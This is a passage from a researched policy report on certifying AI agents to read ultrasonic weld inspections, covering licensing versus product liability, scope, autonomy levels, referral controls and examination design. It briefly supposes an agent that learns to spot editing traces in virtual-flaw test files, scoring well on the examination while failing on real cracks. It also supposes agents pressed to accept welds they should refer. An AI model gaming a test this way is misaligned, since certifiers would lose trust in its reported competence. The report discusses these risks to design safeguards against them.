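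In April 2026, Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the licensing model in their own proposal. Bergman told Penn LDI that a clinical agent would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates in the US medical licensing examinations before it entered supervised practice. A new federal office would certify it for a defined scope in a particular setting. A median standard depends on how well the people it is based on perform, so it could be very low in weld inspection, where the average operator in the first PANI trial found 56% of the flaws.

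Licensing opens a market to qualified agents as well as restricting unqualified ones, and some of its supporters are not chiefly concerned with safety. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a draft for US states, would license clinical AI by role and states that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners. According to GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*, AI health companies are lobbying for a single national licence to avoid seeking approval state by state.

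### Is this product safety under another name?

Critics reply that an AI agent is a manufactured product, and that existing law already deals with dangerous products. Regulators can demand tests before sale and order recalls afterwards. In many countries, a person injured by a defective product can claim against its maker without proving negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. These critics see no benefit in calling the agent a practitioner, and they argue that doing so may let the manufacturer escape liability.

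Some evidence suggests that the label affects legal responsibility. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, told Law360 that the FDA's decision not to treat medical chatbots as devices lets their makers evade legal responsibilities. The dispute arose after Utah allowed an AI system to renew certain prescriptions. The Cicero Institute's bill explicitly defines a clinical AI service as something other than a commercial device. However, a licence would not settle who pays damages. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2025) notes that courts might still have to decide between a claim against a product's maker and a claim against the doctor or hospital that used it.

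Supporters of licensing reply that product rules assume a product with a fixed purpose. Penn LDI argues that general models don't fit this assumption because they perform so many clinical functions that no finite set of tests covers them. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, a journal editorial on the Bressman proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) add that these models make probabilistic errors resembling human lapses of knowledge or judgement. But they concede that existing rules can adequately handle many single-purpose tools, and that some central regulation would probably have to continue alongside a licence.

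That concession largely decides the case of the weld-reading agent, which has one purpose and three possible answers. The critics are right that it should legally remain a product, with a maker who is liable for defects. They are less convincing if they mean that the inspectors' scheme has nothing to offer. Product law can require an agent to be safe enough, but someone still has to find out how often it misses a crack, in which pipes, and whether it refers the right cases. A product certifier can do this using the scheme's practical examinations on hidden flaws, narrow scope and supervised first cases, without calling the agent a professional.

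The product route also has gaps, as the EU's AI Act shows. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two main ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers products, and safety components of products, that come under certain EU product laws. The second covers a list of sensitive uses, including safety components in the supply of gas, water and electricity. An agent that clears welds on a gas main could plausibly come under the list, but the Act does not mention weld inspection, and an agent used in a pipe factory might fall outside the list.

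The provider of a high-risk system has to complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself, with no equivalent of the independent examiner with a hidden master report. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and leaves the detail to technical standards. A provider that follows the official European standards is presumed to conform, but according to the European Commission, the standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline.

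The EU then postponed the requirements. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed the delay on late standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the requirements will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the listed uses, and from August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

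For machinery, the EU has dropped the separate AI assessment. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer will go through one assessment under machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that it is also unsettled when a change to a certified learning system requires a new assessment. So at the end of 2026, a plant cannot rely on the AI Act for assurance about a weld-reading agent. ENIQ's method is voluntary and comes from the nuclear industry, but it is available now, and ENIQ says its principles also suit other industries.

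### Who answers for a missed crack

An inspector with a certificate still needs the employer's written authorisation, because BINDT treats the certificate only as evidence of general competence at the time of the examination. The employer must also provide any job-specific training and answer for the results. Self-employed inspectors take on all the employer's duties. Guidance on AI in inspection from Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial plant, also leaves responsibility with qualified people and organisations.

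On paper, the arrangement needs little change to cover an agent. The inspection company would authorise a specific frozen version of the agent to read specified welds at a specified plant, and would name the person who receives its referrals. Under ENIQ's method, the plant operator has ultimate responsibility for the inspection procedure and must ensure that the qualification still applies when the inspection takes place.

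Neither company can help an agent the way an employer helps a struggling inspector, by asking why the inspector dismissed an echo and arranging more training. If an agent misses a type of crack because its training data contained too few examples, only the developer can find the cause and fix it, but the developer may never have seen the plant's recordings.

Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee or control, so each party might have a defence. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, think this defence is weaker than it sounds. Under ordinary negligence rules, a company needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, and it is now common knowledge that agents sometimes behave unpredictably. They cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website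 chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A company therefore cannot avoid liability by blaming its agent, but this doesn't settle how the developer and the companies that use the agent should share liability. Blycha and colleagues regard strict liability for the user as an open question.

Britain has settled a similar problem for self-driving vehicles by naming the responsible company in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle for self-driving only if there is an "authorised self-driving entity", usually expected to be the manufacturer or software developer. This company is responsible for how the vehicle drives for as long as the authorisation lasts. It must have good repute and good financial standing, and be able to meet its obligations. Regulators can fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend the authorisation. Withholding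 safety information or giving false information can be a crime.

The Act also protects the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. That person must take over when the vehicle issues a proper request, and is responsible for the driving from then on. If nobody on board is in charge, a separately licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of how it works.

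Much of this would suit the weld-reading agent. Referring a weld to an inspector resembles a request to take over. The inspector should answer for decisions on referred welds, but not for a weld the agent accepted without referring it. The developer would be the named company for the frozen version, because only the developer can repair the model. Like the licensed operator, the inspection company would answer for using the agent within its scope and giving it sound data.

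The weld case is harder because a missed crack may grow for a decade, whereas a self-driving car's serious mistake usually becomes obvious within seconds. By then the developer may have gone out of business or withdrawn the product. The test of financial standing would have to cover a much longer period, and the scheme would need insurance that outlasts the company. British law already makes the insurer pay the victims of a self-driving crash first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under a similar rule, people injured by a burst pipe would not have to prove which of three companies was to blame for the missed crack.

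### What replaces a conscience and a livelihood

Human inspectors also have personal reasons to be careful. BINDT requires every candidate and certificate holder to agree to a code of ethics. An inspector who falsifies a report may lose their certificate and therefore their career, and many would be ashamed to sign for a weld they had not examined properly.

Arbel and colleagues believe that the law can give AI agents incentives. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity owned by humans and run by AI agents, which could hold money and computing power and could be sued. Agents that need those resources to reach their goals would have reason to avoid paying damages. This requires agents to have lasting goals and to be able to change course in response to a threat, though Arbel and colleagues stress that they need not be conscious. A frozen agent that forgets each weld before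 it reads the next has neither, so a fine would not change its later decisions. Sanctions therefore have to reach the people who build such an agent, choose it and write its instructions.

Lauri Lovén's *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) suggests one way to reach them, through a hypothetical professional credential whose holder is strictly liable for the AI-produced work he or she signs. A Level 3 inspector with such a credential would have good reason to question a suspiciously low referral rate. But the holder would also take on the risk of thousands of decisions that no individual could check or afford to insure, so the personal penalty would have to be for something a person can control, such as approving the agent's use or concealing its failures.

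Companies can lose their livelihood too, since a developer whose certificate is withdrawn loses the income from every copy at once. This gives developers a stronger incentive to avoid faults than any single inspector has, but also more to gain from hiding them. A regulator may also hesitate to stop a system on which hundreds of plants depend. Criminal penalties for withholding safety information, as in the Automated Vehicles Act, address the first danger. Keeping enough human inspectors in practice to take over would help with the second, though plants will be reluctant to pay for it.

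A code of ethics also gives an inspector grounds to refuse when a manager wants a doubtful weld accepted before the plant restarts, and money cannot easily replace that protection. An agent follows instructions that the same manager may be able to edit, so its rules for rejecting and referring welds should be part of the frozen version, where the inspection company cannot change them without losing the certificate. The certifier should also receive the referral figures directly, and the examination should include cases where someone presses the agent to accept a weld it should refer.

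## Setting the scope and the level of authority

Once the certifier has fixed the agent's version, it has to decide which welds the agent may read and what the agent may do without asking anyone. A human inspector's certificate specifies both by method, sector and level. These labels can be short because people in the trade know roughly what a Level 2 inspector of pipe welds has learned. They don't have that knowledge about a new agent, so its certificate has to spell out the task, the operating conditions and the agent's authority.

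### Translating the human certificate

An agent's certificate should name the tasks it covers as well as the inspection method. ENIQ divides the analysis of inspection data into detecting an indication, characterising it (as flat or rounded, buried or open to the surface) and sizing it. A human ultrasonic inspector learns all three, but a developer may have trained a model for only one. An agent that detects cracks but measures them badly should not decide that a crack is short enough to leave in service.

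For an agent, the sector becomes a list of operating conditions. Bureau Veritas, which certifies ships, offers a format for this list in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025). The developer lists what the system does, the conditions it needs, its limits and its foreseeable misuses. In the guidelines' example, a self-steering ship needs more than 2 nautical miles of visibility and at least 90% data coverage from its sensors, and the foreseeable misuses include sailing through ice. For a weld-reading agent, the conditions would include the type of steel, the wall thickness, the probe and a complete scan. One foreseeable misuse is giving it stainless steel welds because the usual analyst is away. The guidelines exclude language models, so they would not cover an agent built on one, but a certifier could borrow the format.

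An agent's certification level defines its authority. Bureau Veritas grades automation separately for each task, from A0, where people control everything, to A4, where the system acts alone and informs the operator only in an emergency. In one example, software marks corrosion on an image and an operator confirms its class. Separate grades are more useful than one level for the whole agent, because an agent may be competent to hold a doubtful weld for inspection but not to clear it.

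### ENIQ's four uses of machine learning

ENIQ distinguishes four uses of machine learning according to how much of the analysis people still do.

| What the software does | What the human reads | What needs qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a finished human analysis | Everything, before the software's check | The tasks the software performs, if its results could influence the analyst |
| Alerts the analyst during the analysis | Everything, with suspicious areas marked | The model that produces the alerts |
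| Replaces part of the analysis | Only the areas the software marks | Detection and positioning, plus characterisation and sizing if the software does them |
| Replaces the whole analysis | Nothing | Detection, positioning, characterisation and sizing |

An AI agent that only checks finished work still needs qualification, because it works much like an alert once the analyst starts to defer to it. An alert from a poor model could make a good analyst perform worse. If software marks three areas of a scan, for example, the analyst will probably study those areas more closely and the rest less, even though the analyst remains responsible for the whole scan.

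When the analyst reads only the marked areas, the software takes over responsibility for everything it leaves unmarked. ENIQ also includes in this category some software that processes the data before the analyst reads it. If that software removes a faint echo as noise, the analyst cannot find it.

According to ASNT, the American society for non-destructive testing, the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden began using AI in June 2025 to screen ultrasonic data from the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel head, and human experts make the final decisions. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes the work this saves. An analyst may have to read the equivalent of four miles of data for one vessel head, in which a flaw might occupy a quarter of an inch. In field trials the software marked about 3% of the data, or some 630 feet in four miles.

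Before the analysts could take their part of the qualification test, the software had to find every known flaw in the blind samples, and it did. At the plant, the analysts still read all the data at first. Within several days they were confident that the software was missing nothing, and at the next outage they relied on it from the start. But those few days of agreement are weak evidence, because the metal had almost no flaws to miss. The blind test is much better evidence. EPRI Journal adds that removing human review altogether would require substantial further evidence and changes to regulation.

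The weld-reading agent has more authority than the Ringhals software because nobody reviews the welds it accepts. It replaces the whole analysis for those welds but works more like an alert for the welds it refers, so it needs qualification for both roles.

### Autonomy and consequences

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The user is an operator at Level 1, a collaborator at Level 2 and a consultant at Level 3. At Level 4 the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent gets stuck or needs consent for a consequential action. At Level 5 the user is an observer who can switch the agent off. These levels are unrelated to the inspectors' Levels 1 to 3. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every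 action.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes "autonomy certificates", which would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", a reasoned argument that it will not exceed that level, and an outside body would run private tests. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate could lapse until the outside body reviewed it.

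To find an agent's level, the tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent alone. If it fails, a person gives it a little help, such as approving or rejecting its proposals, and more in each later round until it passes. Suppose the pass mark is finding 95% of the flaws in a set of recordings. An agent that finds 80% alone, but reaches 95% when an inspector decides the cases it refers, would be at Level 4.

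This is a good way to measure how much an agent depends on people, but the result depends on the pass mark, and Feng and colleagues do not say how to choose one. They also recommend Level 4 for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions, whereas the weld-reading agent would make many high-stakes ones. An autonomy certificate would therefore describe the agent's independence accurately without showing whether it was acceptable.

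ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025) starts from the consequences of failure. The plant's operator, sometimes in agreement with the regulator, gives each inspection a "qualification level", which reflects how much confidence is needed that the inspection will work. Three levels are usually enough. The choice depends mainly on the component's importance to safety or risk and on whether the plant has other protection, such as continuous monitoring. Risk here means the probability of failure multiplied by its consequences, but a component that rarely fails may still need the highest level if its failure would be catastrophic.

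The qualification body then decides what evidence that level requires. For the main welds of a reactor vessel, it might ask for exact replicas with realistic flaws and a long technical justification. For a minor component, a short statement based on existing evidence may be enough. The evidence required also depends on how difficult the inspection is. ENIQ thinks written justification alone could often qualify the inspection of a simple pipe weld in ferritic steel, such as ordinary carbon steel. An awkwardly shaped weld in austenitic stainless steel, whose coarse grains scatter sound, needs more work.

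A certificate for an agent needs both scales. An agent might have the same freedom to accept welds on a drain line and on a main steam pipe, but the steam pipe calls for much stronger evidence. A regulator should have to agree to the qualification level, because an operator who chooses it alone could save money by choosing a low one.

### Does competence carry over to similar welds?

A person who earns a certificate on a few pipe welds is certified for pipe butt welds of many sizes, on the assumption that competence on one weld predicts competence on similar ones. This is only roughly true of people, since the PANI operators did far better on a simple vessel weld than on harder shapes. Certification bodies partly allow for this by certifying some types of weld separately. BINDT separates plate welds from pipe welds, as does an Indian scheme listed in *Certification of Persons*, a record kept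 by India's accreditation board, NABCB.

Software can be far more uneven. In work for the NRC, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on ultrasonic data from a stainless steel plate with four saw cuts, then tested it on a section of stainless steel pipe with three fatigue cracks (*Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*). The network classed all 480 samples as sound, including the 128 that contained a crack. The deepest crack ran through about two-thirds of the wall. The network's accuracy was still 73%, because the other 352 samples were sound. The 128 samples came from only three cracks, so they amount to one failure on one pipe, but an agent that failed like this at work would clear deeply cracked pipe.

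The network failed after moving from plate to pipe, a boundary used in human certificates, but this is weak support for the inspectors' categories. A network of the same type, trained on the same plate, did well on another section of stainless steel pipe, finding 262 of 270 flaw samples (97%) with no false calls. That pipe had four saw cuts as well as three cracks, which may have helped, though the network probably recognised most of the crack samples too, since it missed only eight samples in all. An examiner who had read only descriptions of the two pipes could hardly have predicted which one the software would fail on.

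Commercial software also performs unevenly. The system at Ringhals, which the Finnish company Trueflaw helped develop, found every flaw in its blind test. *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* reports tests by Elen and colleagues of another Trueflaw model on welds between different metals, using data recorded by the same procedure as its training data. The April 2025 version found 37 of 40 flaws, and more than half of its reported indications were false. A version from that summer found all the flaws but made even more false calls. These tests differ too much from the one at Ringhals to rank the models, but they show that a buyer can't infer performance on one kind of ultrasonic data from success on another, even when the software comes from the same company.

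Better training can reduce the problem. Elen and colleagues made extra training images by shifting the originals, changing their brightness and adding noise. This raised an anomaly-detection model's scores from between about 0.6 and 0.98 to at least 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, trained models on about 500 labelled samples from one weld specimen. With carefully prepared data, the models performed well on three other specimens. Several of the same researchers worked on both projects, so the contrast probably doesn't come from some researchers being more optimistic than others. A model's competence can carry over from one weld to another, but someone has to test whether it has.

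A limit on flaw size also leaves out other differences that affect detection. Engineers usually describe probability of detection, the chance of finding a flaw of a given kind, by the flaw's length or depth alone. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) explains that flaws of the same size can be easier or harder to find depending on their angle, position and the inspection conditions. Suppose an agent finds only 40% of 3 mm cracks at the least favourable tenth of angles, but 95% at the other angles. Its average is almost 90%. Where safety is at stake, the paper favours reporting detection for the harder cases, so that a good average cannot conceal them.

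This evidence weakens the case for using ENIQ's lightest qualifications on AI. At a low qualification level, ENIQ lets assessors rely on evidence from similar inspections, or on flat plates with simple notches if the technical justification can relate the results to the real component. The network that missed every crack had learned from such a plate. Assessors can use physics to relate a notch in a plate to a crack in a pipe for conventional ultrasound, but they need to test whether a learned model's performance carries over from one to the other, even where the consequences of failure are modest. The certificate should cover only the combinations of steel, thickness, probe and flaw that the examiners have tested, or that lie between tested ones.

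### Keeping the agent within its scope

A human inspector can refuse a job outside the certificate, but with an agent, the inspection company has to build the limits into the system. The company can restrict what the agent can open and do, check each recording before the agent reads it, and require the agent to refer doubtful cases.

Permissions are the firmest of these controls. The company can give the agent access only to welds on an approved list and make its "accept" button work only for those welds. But the list is only as accurate as the plant's records. If a contractor replaced a length of carbon steel pipe with stainless steel and nobody updated the drawings, the agent would have permission to read welds in the wrong metal. Permissions also cannot improve the agent's judgement, so it can still choose the wrong action from those it is allowed.

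Input checks catch some of these errors. A simple program can confirm the probe type, look for gaps in the scan and compare the recorded wall thickness with the echo from the pipe's far surface. A statistical check can also measure how far a recording differs from the training data. If any check fails, the safe response is to hold the recording for an inspector. This is simpler than the response required of Bureau Veritas's self-steering ship, which has to slow down or hand over to its crew while still moving.

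No input check can confirm the type of flaw, because the agent is reading the recording to find out whether a flaw exists. EDF had designed its Civaux inspections for a different kind of crack from the one in the pipes, so the steel, thickness and probe could all have been within scope even though the crack was not. An engineer has to judge beforehand which kinds of damage could occur in each pipe, and may be wrong.

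The remaining option is referral, which depends on the agent recognising that a case is beyond it. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval. In the PANI trial, two operators could not interpret the echoes from an old boiler, and they knew they couldn't. The network that missed all the cracks classed them as sound metal, and it had no option besides "cracked" and "sound". A "refer" option would have helped only if the network's uncertainty had been higher on the cases it got wrong.

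ENIQ expects a model given unfamiliar data to make more false calls before it starts missing flaws, because a weld has far more places where a model can make a false call than where it can miss a flaw. It therefore suggests monitoring the false call rate as an early warning. This is worth doing, but it would not have caught the network's failure on the cracked pipe, where the network made no false calls. The plant should treat a sudden fall in reported indications as seriously as a rise.

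Referral can also fail when the agent refers too many cases. Suppose it reads 1,000 welds a day and refers 100 of them, each needing a 20-minute review. Those reviews would take more than 33 hours of inspectors' time a day. With two inspectors on eight-hour shifts, each referred weld gets less than ten minutes, and the inspectors may begin to approve whatever the agent suggests. Feng and colleagues call this "rubber stamping" and have no tested remedy for it. A certificate can limit the damage by capping the number of referrals per inspector and requiring the agent to stop when it reaches the cap.

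Several controls that rely on the same record can fail together. The approved list, the file's label and the agent's instructions would all give the replaced pipe's metal as carbon steel, although it is stainless steel. The agent might then dismiss scattered echoes from the metal as noise and accept a cracked weld. A technician who tests the metal with a handheld analyser before the scan would give the system one fact that does not come from the drawings.

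### A scope for the weld-reading agent

The inspection standards are a starting point for setting the scope. *Non-destructive testing of welds* (ISO, 2019) covers automated phased array testing of simple, full-penetration welds at least 6 mm thick, in low-alloy or fine-grained steel. Austenitic steel requires a further standard, and a separate one (ISO, 2018) covers walls of 3.2 to 8 mm. A scope that starts at 8 mm avoids most of the overlap between the two thickness ranges. The other figures below are illustrative, and a certifier would adjust them to match the examination specimens.

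| Part of the scope | Terms for one frozen version |
|---|---|
| Task | Detect and characterise indications in recorded phased array data, and measure their length |
| Material and joint | Full-penetration butt welds in low-alloy or fine-grained steel pipe, with the metal confirmed by a test at the weld |
| Dimensions | Wall thickness 8 to 25 mm, outside diameter 200 to 600 mm |
| Probe and data | One named probe and procedure, scans from both sides of the weld, no gap longer than 5 mm |
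| Flaw types | Lack of fusion, incomplete penetration and fatigue cracks along the weld, at least 10 mm long and 2 mm high |
| Permitted decisions | Accept a weld with no reportable indication; reject a weld with an indication clearly over the limit, which puts it on hold until a Level 2 inspector has read the recording |
| Mandatory referrals | Any failed input check; a length within 20% of the limit; a change since an earlier scan; a previous repair; different answers when the agent reads the file three times |
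| Exclusions | Stainless steel, castings and joints between different metals; nozzles, T-joints and nodes; cracks across the weld; pipes where an engineer considers stress corrosion possible; accepting welds at the highest qualification level |

A separate program should apply the mandatory referrals wherever it can, so that they don't depend on the agent's confidence. The program can compare a length with a limit or detect that three answers differ, but it cannot detect that the agent has mistaken a crack for the ridge inside the weld. Repeated readings won't reveal that mistake either if the agent makes it each time.

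Under this scope, the agent may accept a weld on its own, but an inspector must confirm any rejection because cutting out a sound weld is expensive and the replacement could have flaws of its own. Inspectors do not check acceptances because reviewing every accepted weld would remove most of the reason for using the agent. The permission to accept is therefore the most dangerous part of the certificate. At the highest qualification level, the agent loses this permission and may only mark suspicious areas for an inspector who reads the whole recording.

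## Designing the practical examination

The scope lists the welds an agent may judge and the decisions it may make. The examiner must test whether it can make them correctly. Human candidates sit theory papers as well as a practical, but a good theory mark is much weaker evidence of competence for an AI agent than for a human.

### Why theory papers prove little

A person who answers 28 of 40 multiple-choice questions on ultrasonic theory has normally spent days training with a probe, so the mark suggests some practical skill as well as a good memory. A language model can answer the same questions from textbooks in its training data without ever having read a scan. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Without web search, the two best agents each solved 46, although many of the problems depend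 on formulas from specialist papers. The researchers concluded that the models had memorised large parts of the literature, so the ultrasound questions would be easy for them.

People tend to develop knowledge of theory and skill with recordings together, whereas software can have either without the other. The system that screens data at Ringhals found every flaw in its blind samples, but a network trained only to mark suspicious signals could not read a question paper.

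Medical research shows that a model's knowledge may be of little use to people who depend on it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written accounts of medical problems, drawn from ten scenarios. Each person had to name a likely condition and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever sources they liked.

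Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out important details, and sometimes did not adopt a model's correct suggestion.

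Those models are from 2024 and current ones are much stronger, so the figures may be out of date. But the models already had the knowledge that was lost in the exchange with the user, so a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily do better. The weld-reading agent depends on a similar exchange whenever it refers a weld to an inspector.

A theory paper can still serve as a cheap screen. An agent should have to get the acceptance limits right before it takes the practical, but it should not be certified on the theory paper alone.

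### How examiners build a human practical

BINDT requires specimens with shapes found in the field and flaws of the kinds that occur in manufacture or service. The flaws may be natural or artificial. Each specimen carries an identifying mark, which the examiner hides where possible so that candidates cannot match it to an answer they have heard. A data file's name or scan date could identify a specimen in the same way.

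To prepare the master report, two certified people evaluate the specimen independently. Under BINDT's (2020) rules for examination bodies, if they disagree significantly about the presence, location or type of flaws, they repeat the evaluation until they agree. The chief examiner then signs the report. It covers only what the candidate's method and technique can reveal, so a candidate using ultrasound, for example, doesn't lose marks for a flaw that ultrasound could not have shown.

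An examiner reviews the master report after the specimen's first five to ten uses. If more than half the candidates fail to report and characterise all the flaws they are required to find, the examination body must reconsider whether the specimen is suitable. This rule is a sensible check on the master report, but it may also remove specimens that are merely hard. It would have cast doubt on the PANI specimens with flaws that only one operator found.

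BINDT's *Grading PCN Practical Examinations*, a 2016 guide that BINDT has since replaced, gives the marks for a Level 2 ultrasonic specimen when the candidate does not also write an instruction for it:

| What the examiner marks | Marks |
|---|---|
| Checking the equipment | 10 |
| Choosing the technique, setting up and running the test | 20 |
| Detecting the flaws that candidates must report | 15 |
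| Describing their type, position and size | 15 |
| Judging them against the acceptance limits | 15 |
| Writing the report | 10 |
| Total | 85 |

A candidate who misses one mandatory flaw loses all 55 marks in the last four rows and can score at most 30 out of 85, or 35%, a clear fail. A candidate who reports a flaw that does not exist loses only the 15 marks for detection, so one who does everything else perfectly scores 70 out of 85, or 82%, and passes.

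It makes sense to penalise a missed flaw more heavily than a false call, but these marks would be too lenient on false calls by an agent. An agent that reads recorded data does not handle the equipment, so the first 30 marks would not apply. After a false call, it could still score 40 out of the remaining 55, or 73%. It could therefore report a nonexistent flaw on every specimen and still pass.

BINDT also requires weld specimens to contain reportable flaws, so a human candidate never has to declare a whole weld sound. The agent would do this for most welds, and nobody would check the welds it accepted. Its examination therefore needs many sound welds, including some with harmless echoes that look like those from cracks.

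### ENIQ's changes for machine learning

For a conventional inspection, ENIQ uses an open trial, in which the developer knows about the flaws and shows that the procedure can find them, and a blind trial, in which the operator does not know about them. For machine learning, ENIQ recommends a single blind trial that tests both the procedure and its operation, because the human operator has less to do. It also keeps the specimens independent of the model's development, because a developer who had seen them could adjust the model to find those particular flaws.

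An overfitted model has been fitted too closely to familiar data, so it does well on the data used to develop it and badly on new flaws. Developers therefore separate the data used to train a model from the data used to monitor its training, and ENIQ expects a further set for the final evaluation. All images of a given weld have to go in the same set. If a developer cuts one recording into a hundred images and divides them between the sets, the model may recognise a weld it was trained on.

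ENIQ also suggests including flaws smaller than the required size, to measure the margin by which a system passes. Suppose two agents are required to find cracks as small as 2 mm high, and both find every 2 mm crack in the examination. Of the 1.5 mm cracks, one agent finds 90% and the other finds 20%. Both meet the requirement, but a slightly noisy recording is more likely to make the second agent miss a 2 mm crack. That agent's certificate might therefore need a larger minimum crack size or tighter limits on noise.

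The worst-case flaws in a conventional trial, such as a crack angled so that it sends little sound back to the probe, are also hard for software. But software may miss an echo that any inspector would notice, so ENIQ suggests also treating flaw types that were rare in the training data as worst cases. If a developer trained a model on 4,000 fatigue cracks and 12 examples of incomplete penetration, the examiner should include many flaws of the second type.

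This depends on the developer's records. When an agent runs on a general-purpose model, the inspection company is unlikely to have them, and the AI company may not know how many weld scans its training data contained. The examiner would then have to look for the agent's weaknesses by testing it. A pilot test could cover each combination of flaw type, wall thickness and position. The examiner could then draw the hardest examination files from the combinations where the agent did worst, using welds that were not in the pilot.

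ENIQ's example of a pass criterion is 100% detection of flaws at or above the required size, with limits on errors in sizing and position. A perfect score is stronger evidence when the test contains more flaws. A pass criterion also needs a limit on false calls, which ENIQ says often get only secondary attention. The later Trueflaw model that Elen and colleagues tested made many false calls but would still have met a criterion based on detection alone.

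ENIQ published this guidance in 2021, and the first issue is still the one listed in the publisher's catalogue, SNETP's *ENIQ reports*. The guidance does not explain how to mark a system that may decline to decide.

### Virtual flaws

Virtual flaws make a large test set less expensive because not every flaw needs its own piece of steel. A technician scans a specimen with a real crack, then scans defect-free welds of the same kind. Software isolates the crack's echoes and inserts them into the recordings of the defect-free welds. It can also move the echoes or change their strength to imitate cracks of other sizes. A few cracked specimens can produce thousands of different files. The 12 inspectors in *Virtual round robin* read data of this kind.

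Virkkunen and colleagues used the same technique to train a neural network in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2021). They started with three cracks, between 1.6 and 8.6 mm deep, in a stainless steel pipe weld. On phased array data from the weld, the network detected flaws better than human inspectors did. This was an important result for a task that had long been hard to automate, but the thousands of training files all came from those three cracks, so the result does not show how well the network would detect others. Performance can drop sharply, as it did in tests by Elen and colleagues, where the network missed every crack in a different pipe. Virkkunen also co-founded Trueflaw, which sells cracked specimens and inspection software, so independent results would carry more weight.

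The evidence that virtual flaws resemble real ones is less direct. The echoes come from real cracks, and inspectors have trained on virtual flaws, which suggests that people find them convincing. Success in training a network is weaker evidence, because Elen and colleagues found that even crude alterations can help a model learn. An examination needs files that are as hard to read as real ones, and files with copied echoes may not be, because a copied echo would not show, for example, how a crack interacts with an unusually thick ridge at its new position.

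Unlike a human candidate, a network might detect faint traces of the editing and learn to report those, especially if its developer used the same program to make the training data. It would then do very well in the examination but fail on real cracks.

An examiner can use the program that inserts virtual cracks to copy patches of flaw-free metal into flaw-free recordings. If the agent reports flaws there, it is reacting to the editing. The examiner should also compare the agent's detection rates on real and virtual cracks of similar size and position. ENIQ expects developers to disclose any simulated or augmented training data and allows them to justify it with physical reasoning or studies that vary one factor at a time. Examiners should meet the same standard for their own files.

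### What a simulated case leaves out

Examiners can simulate the work surrounding a recording as well as the flaws in it. Microsoft simulated the work of diagnosis in a test where the candidate starts with limited information, asks for more, orders tests and revises the diagnosis as results arrive. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported early results, and a larger evaluation appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

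According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The evaluation also recorded the evidence the system requested and estimated the cost of its diagnostic tests.

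An examination that makes candidates request information is much closer to practice than one that supplies all the relevant facts, because a candidate can fail by not asking for the decisive test. A weld examination could likewise leave earlier scans in the plant's archive for the agent to find.

A comparison with people also depends on the conditions under which they were tested. The system's 83% is almost four times the physicians' score without references, but just over twice their score with them. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not specialist teams. A certifier who reports that an agent outperforms inspectors should state what materials the inspectors had and whether they could consult a colleague.

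The simulation could not show whether patients would receive better treatment, or fully reproduce a conversation with someone who is frightened or forgets a symptom. Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients did not predict the difficulties real people had. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Past cases are a useful middle stage. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel tested an OpenAI model on several kinds of problem, including actual emergency department cases, and that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. For weld inspection, examiners can use suspect welds that plants have cut out. The original inspection recording has the noise and gaps of real work, and the laboratory's examination of the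 metal shows whether the weld was defective. These welds are not a representative sample, though, because somebody already suspected them.

### When the answer key may be wrong

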